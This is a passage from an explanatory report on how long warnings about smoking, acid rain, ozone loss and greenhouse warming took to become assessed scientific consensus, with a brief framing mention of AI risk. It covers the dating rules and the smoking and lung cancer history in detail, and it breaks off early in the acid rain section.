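# How long true hazard warnings took to become scientific consensus, and where AI risk stands

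## What counts as a first warning, and what counts as a consensus?

Scientists have several times warned of a serious hazard years or decades before their field agreed it was real. Four well-documented cases are lung cancer from smoking, acid rain, the loss of stratospheric ozone and greenhouse warming. In each case, a few researchers made the claim, others disputed it, and expert panels eventually confirmed it. The *consensus lag* is the number of years between the warning and the confirmation. These cases matter today partly because researchers have also issued warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), including that people could lose control of autonomous systems, and experts still disagree about those warnings. Comparing the cases requires fixed rules for choosing the start and end dates, because a different choice of first warning can add half a century to a lag.

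Tobacco smoke carries carcinogens, chemicals that can make cells cancerous, into the lungs. Cancer usually appears only after decades of smoking, so deaths rose long after cigarette sales did.

Acid rain starts at power stations and factories that burn coal and oil containing sulphur. The sulphur dioxide from their chimneys turns to acid in the air, travels hundreds of kilometres on the wind and comes down with rain and snow. Lakes and rivers that receive enough of it become too acid for trout and salmon.

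Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, are stable enough to reach that height intact. Sunlight then breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone.

Greenhouse warming comes mainly from carbon dioxide, which people add to the air by burning coal, oil and gas. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off, so the surface warms, ice melts and seas rise.

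### Starting the clock

The English chemist Robert Angus Smith was writing about "acid rain" in 1872, but nearly every later investigator ignored him (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019, *Acid rain and air pollution*). Most hazards have an early mention like this. An *earliest suggestion* is the first published statement that a given cause might produce a given effect, with or without evidence or alarm. A *first credible warning* is the first published work that names a harm and supports it with a testable mechanism or quantitative evidence.

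The early work on greenhouse warming shows that a scientist can suggest a hazard without warning about it. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first model of how carbon dioxide affects temperature at the ground. He wanted to explain the ice ages, and Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, traced his work to debates about their cause in the Stockholm Physics Society. Coal was a side issue. His colleague Arvid Högbom had calculated that a year of industrial coal burning, then 500 million tons, released about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide as the air already held, and he thought that the formation of limestone took up the surplus. In a popular lecture that February, Arrhenius went further and estimated how many centuries of coal burning it would take to double the carbon dioxide in the air. He expected 3 to 4°C of warming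 and was glad that later generations would "live under a warmer sky".

Guy Callendar, an English engineer, came closer in 1938. He compared measurements of carbon dioxide from around 1900 and around 1935 and found a rise, recalculated how much the extra gas would warm the ground, and assembled temperature records that showed the northern hemisphere warming slightly. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, credit his paper as the first to assert that human activity could change the Earth's climate. Callendar had a mechanism and numbers, but he did not warn of harm. In his closing remarks, reprinted in Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world in 1938*, he judged fuel burning "likely to prove beneficial to mankind in several ways". He expected farmers at the northern margin of cultivation to gain, plants to grow better, and the glaciers not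 to return.

Arrhenius gave no warning, so measuring the greenhouse lag from his work would include decades when nobody was resisting a warning from him. A guess at a harm does not count as a first warning either. Norwegian salmon catches dropped in the early 1900s, and in 1927 Knut Dahl proposed acid water as a possible reason fish were disappearing. Grennfelt and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis, which on its own counts as a suggestion rather than a warning.

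The definition of a credible warning does not depend on whether the author later proved right or whether anyone listened, so it can also be applied to a claim that is still in dispute.

### Stopping it

The end of a dispute is harder to date than its beginning. Oreskes points out in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that scientists do not vote on contested questions. They learn what their colleagues think from journals, conferences and hallway conversations, none of which leaves a clear date. The reports of assessment bodies do provide one. An *assessment body* is a group of experts formally appointed to judge all the evidence on a question and report its findings.

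A US National Academies committee that compared eight assessments of global change defined assessments as "collective, deliberative processes by which experts review, analyze, and synthesize scientific knowledge" for decision-makers. These experts weigh existing results rather than produce new ones, and they leave the decisions to others. The committee also argued that a good assessment has to be technically sound, seem fair to interested parties, and address what its users want to know.

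The committee on smoking that reported to the US Surgeon General in 1964 is a nearly pure example of a consensus panel. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, describe how Surgeon General Luther Terry chose ten members from a list of about 150 physicians and scientists who had taken no public position on smoking. Medical associations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, which represented the industry, could each strike any name for any reason. The committee did no new research and made no policy recommendations. Terry's approach produced a panel that was hard to dismiss but limited its expertise. It had one epidemiologist and one statistician, and none of the scientists who had run the main smoking studies.

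Terry's scientific review also took time. Four health associations had written to President Kennedy in June 1961, arguing that the evidence already justified government action and asking for a commission. Activists saw the review as one more delay, and by then at least two groups of public health scientists had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. An assessment date is therefore late, because it marks when agreement was formally recorded, possibly years after most specialists had made up their minds.

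Other signs of agreement come sooner or take less effort to gather, but they measure different things. The 1961 letter was in effect a petition. Its signatories already agreed with one another, and it did not show how many experts disagreed. A survey includes people on both sides, but it adds up individual opinions, and the respondents may not have read the same evidence or had to defend their answers.

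Counting papers is a poor way to date a consensus, because a paper may not endorse a claim either because the question is settled or because the paper is about something else. Oreskes sampled 928 abstracts on global climate change from 1993 to 2003 and found none that rejected a human contribution, but only about a fifth endorsed it explicitly. Most dealt with impacts, methods or ancient climates, and she reasoned that experts do not bother to restate what they all accept. Her count is persuasive evidence that published dissent had become very rare, but it does not show when the question was settled. Citation patterns are a better measure. *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) presents a method for tracking how much a literature divides into camps that cite their own members. On smoking and other settled questions, these divisions lost importance as consensus formed.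 Citation patterns can therefore show when a dispute faded, but an assessment report has the further advantage of stating what the experts agreed on, which can be less than the whole claim.

For that last reason, we measure the time from the first warning to two end points. The *first assessed consensus* is the first report by an assessment body that affirms the central causal claim, or a main part of it. The *attribution finding* is the first assessment that attributes observed harm or change to the suspected cause after testing other explanations.

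The ozone case shows why agreement on a hazard's mechanism must be separated from agreement that it has caused an observed change. *The anthropogenic climate change hazard* (Faragó, 2016) reports that the danger was recognized from theory, and that ground measurements since the 1950s had shown no considerable trend by the 1970s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had an explanation for the lack of a trend: CFCs released at ground level need time to diffuse above 25 kilometres. A panel could endorse that chemistry before anyone had measured an ozone loss, but it could not yet have attributed a loss to CFCs.

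### Detecting a change and attributing it

*Detection* means showing that something has changed more than chance or natural variation would explain. *Attribution* means establishing why it changed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an international body that has assessed climate research since 1988, has worked out the difference most carefully, because temperature varies naturally over years, decades and centuries. In 2001, scientists in the IPCC's Working Group I described detection as finding a signal in noise. Later IPCC guidance gives an example threshold of a less than 10% likelihood that internal variability alone would produce the change.

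Ideally, researchers would attribute a change by running an experiment that varied each suspected cause in turn. They can't do this with only one Earth, so the working group set three conditions instead. The observed change must be unlikely to come entirely from internal variability. It must fit the response expected from the proposed mix of human and natural causes, and it must not fit physically plausible explanations that leave out an important part of that mix.

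Callendar's paper shows why the last condition is needed. His temperature reconstruction agrees well with modern ones, so the warming he saw was real, but he attributed it to carbon dioxide. Archer and Pierrehumbert report that scientists now think this attribution was wrong, and that the human influence did not rise above natural variability until the 1970s.

Smoking presents a similar difficulty. Nobody can ethically assign people to smoke for thirty years, and a *confounder*, a hidden third factor that leads people both to smoke and to develop cancer, could in principle produce the association. The 1964 committee's report therefore set out criteria for judging the evidence, which were whether studies agreed, how strong the association was, how specific it was to the disease, whether smoking came first, and whether the evidence fitted together. All six case-control studies of oesophageal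 cancer (which compared patients with people free of the disease) showed a link with smoking, as did all four of bladder cancer. The committee still declined to call smoking a cause of either, though it did so for cancers of the lung and larynx in men. Later research has clearly tied smoking to all four cancers, so this kind of caution can delay the acceptance of true claims.

In Germany around 1980, foresters found trees with thinning crowns and yellowing needles over wide areas. Semb counts at least three competing explanations in *Sulphur dioxide*, none of which met a strict standard of cause and effect. Because the damage was never securely attributed to acid rain, the dates for acid rain in this report concern lakes and fish.

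Even a sound attribution stays open to revision in principle because, as the IPCC scientists noted, nobody can predict what alternative explanations may emerge later. Each rival explanation that fails a test makes the remaining ones less likely. When an assessment body issues an attribution finding, it is judging that the serious rivals known at the time have failed.

### Agreement is not action

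The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects case histories of environmental and health hazards. Its editors asked each contributor to date the early warnings and, separately, to analyse how people had used the information. This report makes the same separation. Its lags run from warning to finding, and the dates of laws and treaties are only for comparison.

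Governments have acted both well before the science was settled and long after. Faragó reports that the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned non-essential uses of CFCs between 1977 and 1979, before anyone had established that ozone was being lost. In 1983 Germany's Council of Environmental Advisers doubted the scientific explanation for the dying forests but still held that the dirtier coal plants should already have had equipment to remove sulphur from their flue gas. Laws reflect costs, lobbying and diplomacy as well as evidence. Agreement on a cause also does not settle how to respond. Oreskes points out that scientists could agree that climate warming was real while people reasonably differed over what to do about it.

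### The working dates

| Marker | Rule | Smoking | Acid rain | Ozone | Greenhouse warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | First published work to name a harm and support it with a testable mechanism or numbers | 1939 | 1968 | 1974 | 1956 |
| First assessed consensus | First assessment to affirm the central causal claim or a main part of it | 1957 | 1977 | 1976 | 1979 |
| Attribution finding | First assessment to ascribe observed harm or change to the cause, after testing alternatives | 1964 | 1990 | 1988 | 1995 |

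Several of these dates have serious alternatives. For smoking, the 1964 date for the attribution finding is doubtful. In June 1957 a health minister told the House of Commons that Britain's Medical Research Council blamed smoking for a major part of the great increase in male lung-cancer deaths over the previous 25 years (Hansard, 1957). The same year, an American study group declared that smoking was a cause of the rising incidence "beyond a reasonable doubt". Both groups attributed an observed harm to a cause, so the finding could reasonably be dated to 1957 too. The later date stands because the 1964 committee tested the evidence against explicit causal criteria, one cancer at a time.

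The first warning about acid rain could be dated earlier than 1968, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published a report assembling the evidence that pollution was doing damage in countries far from its source. Between 1955 and 1963, the ecologist Eville Gorham and his colleagues did field studies and experiments in England and Canada on the causes of acid precipitation and its effects on lakes, soils and crops. Gorham recalled a "thundering silence" in response. A warning still counts if it is ignored, so his work may well meet the rule. The 1977 finding, from a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), qualifies only as "a main part" of the claim, because its chief conclusion, as Grennfelt and colleagues quote it, was that sulphur compounds travel long distances and affect the air of other countries.

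In 1971, researchers worried that exhaust from supersonic aircraft could damage the ozone layer, three years before Molina and Rowland wrote about CFCs. A warning about one cause does not count as the first warning about another, so the CFC timeline starts in 1974.

The 1956 date for the first warning of greenhouse warming comes from calculations by the physicist Gilbert Plass. The National Academies committee instead traced the first American concern to 1957, when Roger Revelle and Hans Suess called fossil fuel burning a "large-scale geophysical experiment". The one-year difference hardly matters, but the date of the first assessed consensus is much less certain. In 1965, the President's Science Advisory Committee found a sound basis for linking human activity to rising carbon dioxide, and concluded that warming would follow. The working date is 1979 because a National Research Council group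 devoted specifically to carbon dioxide and climate estimated that year that doubling the gas would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. If the 1965 report counts as an assessment of the question, the greenhouse consensus came fourteen years earlier.

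## How did the link between smoking and lung cancer become accepted?

Around 1900 most doctors never saw a case of lung cancer. The surgeon Alton Ochsner remembered going to an autopsy as a medical student in 1910 because the disease was so unusual, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014). The earliest suggestions about tobacco come from the same period. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* recounts that a German medical student, Hermann Rottmann, linked lung cancer to tobacco dust (not smoke) in 1898, and that Isaac Adler named tobacco and alcohol as possible causes in 1912, in the first monograph on the disease. In 1929 the German physician Fritz Lickint published a paper on tobacco and tobacco smoke as a cause of cancer. Other doctors in the 1920s suspected air pollution, poison gas from the First World War, or the influenza pandemic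 of 1918–19.

Doctors also disagreed about whether lung cancer was actually becoming more common. Recorded deaths from it in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, but several pathologists thought better diagnosis explained most or all of the rise. The statistician Percy Stocks replied that deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnosis. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, accepted his argument and concluded that at least part of the increase must have had another cause.

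### Two German studies

By this report's working dates, the first credible warning came in 1939, when F. H. Müller in Cologne compared 86 men with lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar ages. Three of the cancer patients had been non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men, and 56 of the patients had smoked heavily, compared with 31 of the healthy men.

Four years later Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger did a similar study in Jena. They wrote to the families of people who had died of lung cancer. They also sent questionnaires to 700 local men aged 53 and 54, and included 270 of them in the study. About 3% of the 93 men with lung cancer had been non-smokers, compared with 16% of the 270 local men.

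According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, other researchers in Germany noticed both papers, but English-language scientists seldom cited them until much later, partly because of the war. Doll and Hill did discuss Müller's work in 1950, as one of several small studies that suggested a link between smoking and lung cancer but were not conclusive. They did not mention the Jena study.

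English-speaking doctors also ignored warnings published in English, so war and language can't be the whole explanation. In 1938 the American biometrician Raymond Pearl linked smoking to shorter lives. In 1939 Ochsner and his colleague Michael DeBakey wrote that inhaled smoke was probably responsible for the increase in lung cancer. They were reasoning from patients they had operated on and had no comparison group. Neither publication changed medical opinion much.

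### Working back from the patients

Müller's design is now called a case-control study. Researchers start with people who already have a disease (the cases), find similar people who don't have it (the controls), and ask about each group's past. If smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer, the two groups should have smoked about equally. The method is quick because researchers don't have to wait for healthy people to fall ill. But the answers depend on memory, and a badly chosen control group can make smoking and lung cancer look linked when they aren't.

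Five such studies appeared within nine months in 1950, Thun notes in *When truth is unwelcome*. Ernst Wynder had started the largest American one as a medical student with no training in statistics. He had watched the autopsy of a man with lung cancer, and the widow told him her husband had smoked two packs a day. Wynder's senior partner, the surgeon Evarts Graham, was a heavy smoker who at first saw no need for the study.

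Among Wynder and Graham's 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, only 1.3% were non-smokers, defined as averaging less than one cigarette a day over the previous twenty years. More than half were heavy smokers, who had smoked over 20 a day. Using 882 other male patients, Wynder and Graham estimated that general hospital patients of the same ages would include 14.6% non-smokers and 19.1% heavy smokers.

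In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill expected to find that road tar and car exhaust were to blame. Twenty hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and hospital social workers interviewed 709 people with lung cancer. For each one, they also interviewed a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, normally in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted as a smoker anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year. By that broad definition nearly every man in London smoked, yet the groups still differed:

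| Men in Doll and Hill's 1950 study | Lung cancer | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |

The researchers chose how many people with lung cancer (cases) and without it (controls) to include, so these figures don't give a smoker's risk directly, but they do give an *odds ratio*. The odds of having smoked were 647 to 2 among the cases and 622 to 27 among the controls, and dividing the first by the second gives 14. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so smokers had roughly 14 times the risk of non-smokers. The estimate is imprecise because only two of the cases were non-smokers, but chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a million.

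Thun notes that researchers did not yet have methods for calculating and interpreting odds ratios, so Doll and Hill estimated how many Londoners smoked each amount and compared those estimates with their patients' smoking. Using assumptions they called speculative, they calculated that the risk of lung cancer rose roughly in proportion to daily consumption, and that people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had about 50 times the risk of non-smokers.

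The interviewers nearly always knew which cancer a patient had, so they might have pressed lung cancer patients harder about smoking. Patients with bad chests might also have exaggerated how much they smoked. Doll and Hill could test this because 209 of the people interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out not to have the disease. If the interviewers' expectations had produced the result, these 209 would also have looked like heavy smokers. Instead, their reported smoking matched that of the other patients without lung cancer.

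Doll and Hill then ruled out lung cancer as a cause of smoking, because the smoking always came first. They could not think of any common cause that would lead people to smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. They therefore called smoking "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. Patients who said they inhaled were at no greater risk than those who said they did not, which did not fit this conclusion. Doll and Hill reported this result without explaining it. Four later studies of men did find a link between inhaling and lung cancer.

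### Following the smokers forward

Other scientists' reluctance to accept the conclusion surprised Doll. Most doctors smoked, and Thun thinks this made them as unreceptive as the public. Many physicians also distrusted any proof that was "statistical" and came from outside the laboratory, according to *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004), and a substantial number of senior biostatisticians had more sophisticated doubts about the quality of the data. Doll and Hill had checked for several biases, but a critic could always propose another in how patients remembered their smoking or how researchers chose the controls.

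A cohort study avoids both problems. Researchers record the habits of healthy people, then wait to see who dies and of what. A later diagnosis can't bias what people report about their habits, and researchers don't have to choose a separate control group. But the study has to be enormous, because even among heavy smokers, few people die of lung cancer in any one year.

Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69. *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, by the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, summarised the results in 1959. After four and a half years, 84 of the British male doctors aged 35 and over had died of lung cancer. Among these doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer per 100,000 was 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for those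 who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day.

Hammond and Horn had recorded 448 lung cancer deaths after 44 months. Men who had smoked only cigarettes died of the disease at ten times the rate of men who had never smoked (127.2 against 12.8 per 100,000 a year). Critics had also questioned diagnoses, so they repeated the comparison using the best-documented cases, and left out adenocarcinoma, a type with a weaker link to smoking. In this comparison, the lung cancer death rate of men who smoked more than two packs a day was 64 times that of men who had never smoked. The rate was lower in men who had quit, and lower still in those who had quit longer ago. A third study, of 249,000 holders of US government life insurance, also found a roughly tenfold difference.

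Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician, suggested that the cohorts, too, could be biased if the non-smokers who joined were unusually healthy. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes the reply that this advantage should wear off over the years and narrow the gap between smokers and non-smokers, whereas the gap had widened.

Laboratory evidence came in 1953, when Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger published an experiment in which they painted tar from a smoking machine on the skin of mice. After an average of 71 weeks, about half the mice had tumours. Earlier experimenters, notably Angel Roffo in Argentina, had also produced tumours with tobacco, but critics said they had burned it at unrealistic temperatures. Graham had designed the machine to imitate a human smoker, which largely answered this criticism. The experiment showed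 that cigarette tar contains something carcinogenic, but it left open whether smoke causes cancer in lungs. Attempts to produce lung tumours in animals by exposing them to smoke kept failing.

### Could a hidden factor explain it?

By the late 1950s the most serious objection had shifted from bad data to confounding. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher accepted that smokers got more lung cancer, but he thought this might be because some people inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a vulnerability to the disease. He supported this with a study of twins, which suggested that genes influence smoking habits. Berkson similarly proposed that non-smokers were "biologically self-protective" people who were better at resisting disease in general.

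Berkson's best argument came from the cohort studies. Smokers had higher death rates from heart disease, ulcers, cirrhosis and much else, and he could not believe that one habit caused them all. In Hammond and Horn's data, smoking was associated with 94 extra lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year, but with 363 extra deaths from coronary disease. Berkson thought such a broad association looked more like a difference in the kinds of people who smoked than an effect of smoking.

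Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), replied with a calculation that showed how strong a hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that some factor X causes lung cancer. Let *p₁* be the share of smokers who have X and *p₀* the share of non-smokers. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer for people with X and *b* the smaller risk for people without it. If smokers as a group have nine times the risk of non-smokers, then

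*p₁a* + (1 − *p₁*)*b* = 9 × [*p₀a* + (1 − *p₀*)*b*].

The easiest case for Fisher is one in which nobody gets lung cancer without X, so that *b* is zero. Then *p₁* = 9*p₀*, and X must be exactly nine times as common among smokers. If people without X sometimes get the disease as well, rearranging the equation gives

*p₁*/*p₀* = 9 + (*b*/*ap₀*) × [9(1 − *p₀*) − (1 − *p₁*)].

X has to be commoner among smokers, so 1 − *p₁* is smaller than 1 − *p₀*, and the term in square brackets is positive. The ratio is therefore more than nine. Some worked examples show how demanding this is:

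| How much X raises the risk | Non-smokers with X | Smokers who must have X |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with X get the disease | 10% | 90% |
| 100 times | 10% | 98% |
| 20 times | 5% | 87% |
| 20 times | 10% | More than 100%, so impossible |

The heaviest smokers had a relative risk of about 60, so X would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers. It would also have to become more common with each step up in daily cigarettes.

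Researchers can check any proposed factor against this limit. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, had asked smokers and non-smokers about their personalities. The trait that differed most was a tendency to feel "very often" like smashing things for no good reason. According to Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, 18 of 903 smokers and 7 of 903 non-smokers reported this. The feeling was therefore 2.6 times as common among smokers, which is far too small a difference to explain a ninefold risk, however strongly it affected lung cancer rates.

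Cornfield's inequality cannot rule out a factor that nobody has thought of, but it shifted the burden of argument, because Fisher had no candidate and any candidate now had to meet a very high standard. His genetic version had a second problem, which *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* treats as the decisive one. The lung cancer death rate among white American men rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher's defenders could still have said that some new pollutant was killing genetically vulnerable people who also happened to like cigarettes, but then the pollutant would be the new cause, and the genes would still have to be at least nine times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers. The most direct test, a 1996 comparison of identical twins of whom only one smoked, found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked.

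Berkson reasoned that either something was badly wrong with the cohort studies or smoking caused many diseases. Poole argues that this logic was sound, and smoking does cause many diseases. Cornfield's group gave more weight to ratios, on which lung cancer stood out, than to the absolute number of extra deaths. Poole suspects that this choice delayed agreement about heart disease, which the Surgeon General did not call an unequivocal effect of smoking until 1979.

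### What the panels concluded

The two panels that blamed smoking in 1957 reported before Cornfield's paper appeared. Britain's Medical Research Council said the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence was "direct cause and effect", though it said air pollution might account for some cases. In the United States, two government institutes and two medical charities had set up the Study Group on Smoking and Health in June 1956. Its members held six two-day conferences and considered 16 studies from five countries before reaching their conclusion.

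Britain's Royal College of Physicians could have reported at about the same time. In November 1956, the gastroenterologist Francis Avery Jones asked it to make a statement, but its president, Lord Brain, refused. He thought every doctor already knew of Doll and Hill's work, and he doubted that the College should advise the public at all (Berridge, *Medicine and the Public*, 2007). His successor, Robert Platt, wanted the profession to speak more openly. The College set up a committee in 1959, and its 1962 report identified smoking as a cause of lung cancer. The evidence had grown in the meantime, but the delay had more to do with what physicians thought their job was.

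The US Surgeon General's advisory committee, the panel whose members the tobacco industry had been free to veto, first met in November 1962 and worked in secret. It had 29 case-control studies and seven cohort studies of lung cancer to consider, and it judged them against its five criteria:

- *Consistency*: every case-control study of men found a link, although the researchers had chosen their patients and controls in many different ways. So did all seven cohorts.
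- *Strength*: across the cohorts, smokers died of lung cancer at about 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, with individual studies ranging from 4.9 to 20.2.
- *Specificity*: the committee admitted that smokers had higher death rates from other diseases too, but it did not think there were enough large ratios to cast serious doubt on the conclusion.
- *Temporal relationship*: people usually start smoking decades before lung cancer appears, which the committee thought satisfied the condition "at least superficially".
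- *Coherence*: risk rose with the amount smoked, and deaths had followed the spread of cigarettes. A blind study of lung tissue from 402 men also found abnormal changes in smokers. The animal experiments were a weak spot, since tobacco smoke had still not produced lung tumours except possibly in dogs.

The committee concluded that the effect of smoking on lung cancer in men "far outweighs all other factors". The data for women were less extensive but pointed the same way.

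The criteria set no numerical threshold for accepting a cause. But when Parascandola and colleagues pooled the case-control results, they found that the committee had accepted a cause only where the odds ratio was above 3. It was 5.4 for lung cancer and 4.5 for cancer of the larynx, which the committee accepted, and below 2.5 for the two cancers it turned down. Müller's 1939 figures, from 172 men, also give an odds ratio of 5.4 for lung cancer, but he had no way to rule out bias as the explanation.

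### Which evidence was decisive?

The Surgeon General's 2014 report credits the accumulated evidence rather than any single study, and Zwahlen agrees. That fairly describes why the case became so strong, but some of the evidence contributed more than the rest, and the dates help show which.

The cohort studies are the strongest candidate for the decisive evidence. The case-control results of 1950 had left most doctors unconvinced. The first results from the British doctors study and from Hammond and Horn came out in 1954, and within three years two panels had affirmed that smoking causes lung cancer. Critics who had attributed the earlier results to faulty memories and badly chosen controls lost their main argument, and the debate moved to whether people who smoked were already more prone to lung cancer. The mouse experiment made a causal explanation more plausible, but the 1964 committee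 reached its finding without a convincing animal model of lung cancer. Cornfield's inequality came two years after the first assessed consensus, so it cannot have produced that consensus, though it did make the last serious alternative explanation very hard to defend.

Some critics never accepted the link. In a 1975 book, P. R. J. Burch still denied that smoking was the main cause of lung cancer. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, judged the book against the standard view. Lung cancer incidence rises with roughly the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking, so someone who has smoked for 40 years has at least 16 times the risk of someone who has smoked for 20. Comparing cancer rates in a single year is therefore misleading. In 1940, for example, most men of 70 had taken up cigarettes after the age of 40, if at all, and few women had smoked.

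### What the industry's campaign delayed

The mouse experiment alarmed cigarette makers. In December 1953 the heads of the major American companies met and agreed on a common strategy with advice from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They published a "Frank Statement" across the country that professed concern for public health, and they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's John Hill had persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than avoiding it. They aimed to amplify the sceptics and keep the question looking open.

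Clarence Cook Little, a well-known cancer researcher, became the committee's scientific director. *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (Little, 1960) reports that he and his advisers had given out about $3.5 million in grants by April 1960. He told the public that lung cancer was too complex for a simple cause-and-effect explanation, and that animals breathing smoke had not developed the usual human form of the disease. The second point was true. Much of the industry's argument relied on real gaps in the evidence, which it presented as if they outweighed everything else.

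The industry's campaign did not prevent scientific agreement. The medical profession's resistance between 1950 and 1953 came before the campaign, and the Medical Research Council and the American Study Group both reported within four years of its start. It is harder to say how much the campaign contributed to the seven years between those reports and the 1964 finding. Terry needed a panel above suspicion partly because the industry kept disputing the science. Cornfield and his colleagues complained in 1959 that the evidence would already have been "beyond dispute" if it had concerned a new product with no large industry behind it. But the Kennedy administration also had its own doubts about how much lung cancer less smoking would prevent.

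The campaign probably had a larger effect on the public and on governments. Americans smoked slightly less in 1953 and 1954, when the cancer studies first made news, but consumption then rose sharply. It peaked in the early 1960s at about 4,400 cigarettes a year per adult, several years after the first expert panels had reported. Advertising and addiction would have kept sales high anyway, so nobody can say how much of the recovery the campaign caused. British ministers had their own reasons for caution, including tobacco tax revenue and a reluctance to tell voters to give up a popular habit. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and health warnings appeared on packets in 1971.

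## How did acid rain become accepted as a cause of damage to lakes?

Robert Angus Smith worked out much of the acid rain problem in Manchester. In 1852 he published a detailed report on the chemistry of rain in and around the city, twenty years before the book that introduced the term "acid rain". He may not have been the first, since *Acid rain and its environmental effects* (2016) credits Ducros with recognising acid rain in 1845.

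Eville Gorham found acid rain again in the mid-1950s in the English Lake District, far from any large city. *The Scientific Career of Eville Gorham* (2013) reports that the rain carried mostly sea salt when the wind came from the Irish Sea, and sulphuric acid when it came from the industrial areas of northern Britain. The rural rain was generally more acid than city rain, because ash and dust neutralised some of the acid in cities. Mountain lakes on hard rock had turned acid, while lakes on softer rock had not. Gorham then moved to Ontario, where he and Alan Gordon sampled lakes around metal smelters. The lakes nearest the smelters were extremely acid, and the acidity fell steadily with distance, which made it clear that the smelters were the source.

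Svante Odén compared records from the European Air Chemistry Network with measurements from Scandinavian lakes and rivers. The network had more than 100 stations and had grown out of a Swedish one set up in 1947 to study how much rain fertilised crops. Odén found that both rain and surface water had become more acid over about a decade, while Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions rose, and he blamed sulphur from Britain and central Europe. In a newspaper article in October 1967, he accused the nations of Europe of "chemical warfare". He published his scientific report in 1968.

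Odén warned that sulphur crosses borders in large amounts, acidifies lakes and kills their fish, and damages forests. Scientists tested these three claims separately and got different results.

### From chimney to lake

An acid is a substance that adds hydrogen ions to water, and pH measures how many there are:

pH = −log₁₀[H⁺],

where [H⁺] is the concentration of hydrogen ions in moles per litre. A lower pH means more acid, and each step of one unit is a tenfold change. Pure water has a pH of 7. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6, because carbon dioxide from the air dissolves in it and forms a weak acid. Acid rain typically has a pH between 4 and 5.

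In the air and in cloud droplets, sulphur dioxide picks up more oxygen and then water, and becomes sulphuric acid. Each molecule of the acid releases two hydrogen ions and one sulphate ion:

SO₂ → SO₃ → H₂SO₄ → 2H⁺ + SO₄²⁻.

The National Research Council's *Acid Deposition* (1986) estimates that sulphur and nitrogen compounds stay in the air for hours to weeks and can travel up to 1,000 km. Some of the sulphur lands as gas or fine particles instead of in rain or snow.

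Lakes resist acid at first. Weathering rock supplies them with bicarbonate, which takes up hydrogen ions and turns into water and carbon dioxide. A lake's capacity to neutralise acid in this way is its *alkalinity*. Hard rocks such as granite weather slowly and supply little of it. The table shows what happens, in theory, to a lake that starts with 100 micromoles of bicarbonate per litre and exchanges carbon dioxide freely with the air:

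| Acid added (micromoles of H⁺ per litre) | Bicarbonate left | pH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 100 | Almost none | 5.6 |
| 150 | None | 4.3 |

The first 50 micromoles of acid lower the pH by 0.3, but the last 50 lower it by 1.3. A lake can therefore absorb acid for decades with little visible change and then deteriorate quickly.

Most lake water has first passed through soil, which can make the acid more harmful. Sulphate ions are negatively charged, so when they wash out of the soil, positive ions with an equal total charge must go with them. In soils rich in calcium and magnesium, those elements supply most of the positive charge, and the lake is harmed little. In soils that are already acid, more of the charge comes from hydrogen ions and dissolved aluminium, which damages fish gills.

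### Whose sulphur was it?

Sweden's government took Odén's findings to the OECD within weeks. Most members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. Grennfelt and colleagues recount that the Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, was losing the argument until he mentioned fallout from Chinese nuclear tests, which had drifted between continents. The committee then agreed that acid rain might be worth investigating. Persson's comparison showed that pollution could travel that far, but it didn't establish how much sulphur did so.

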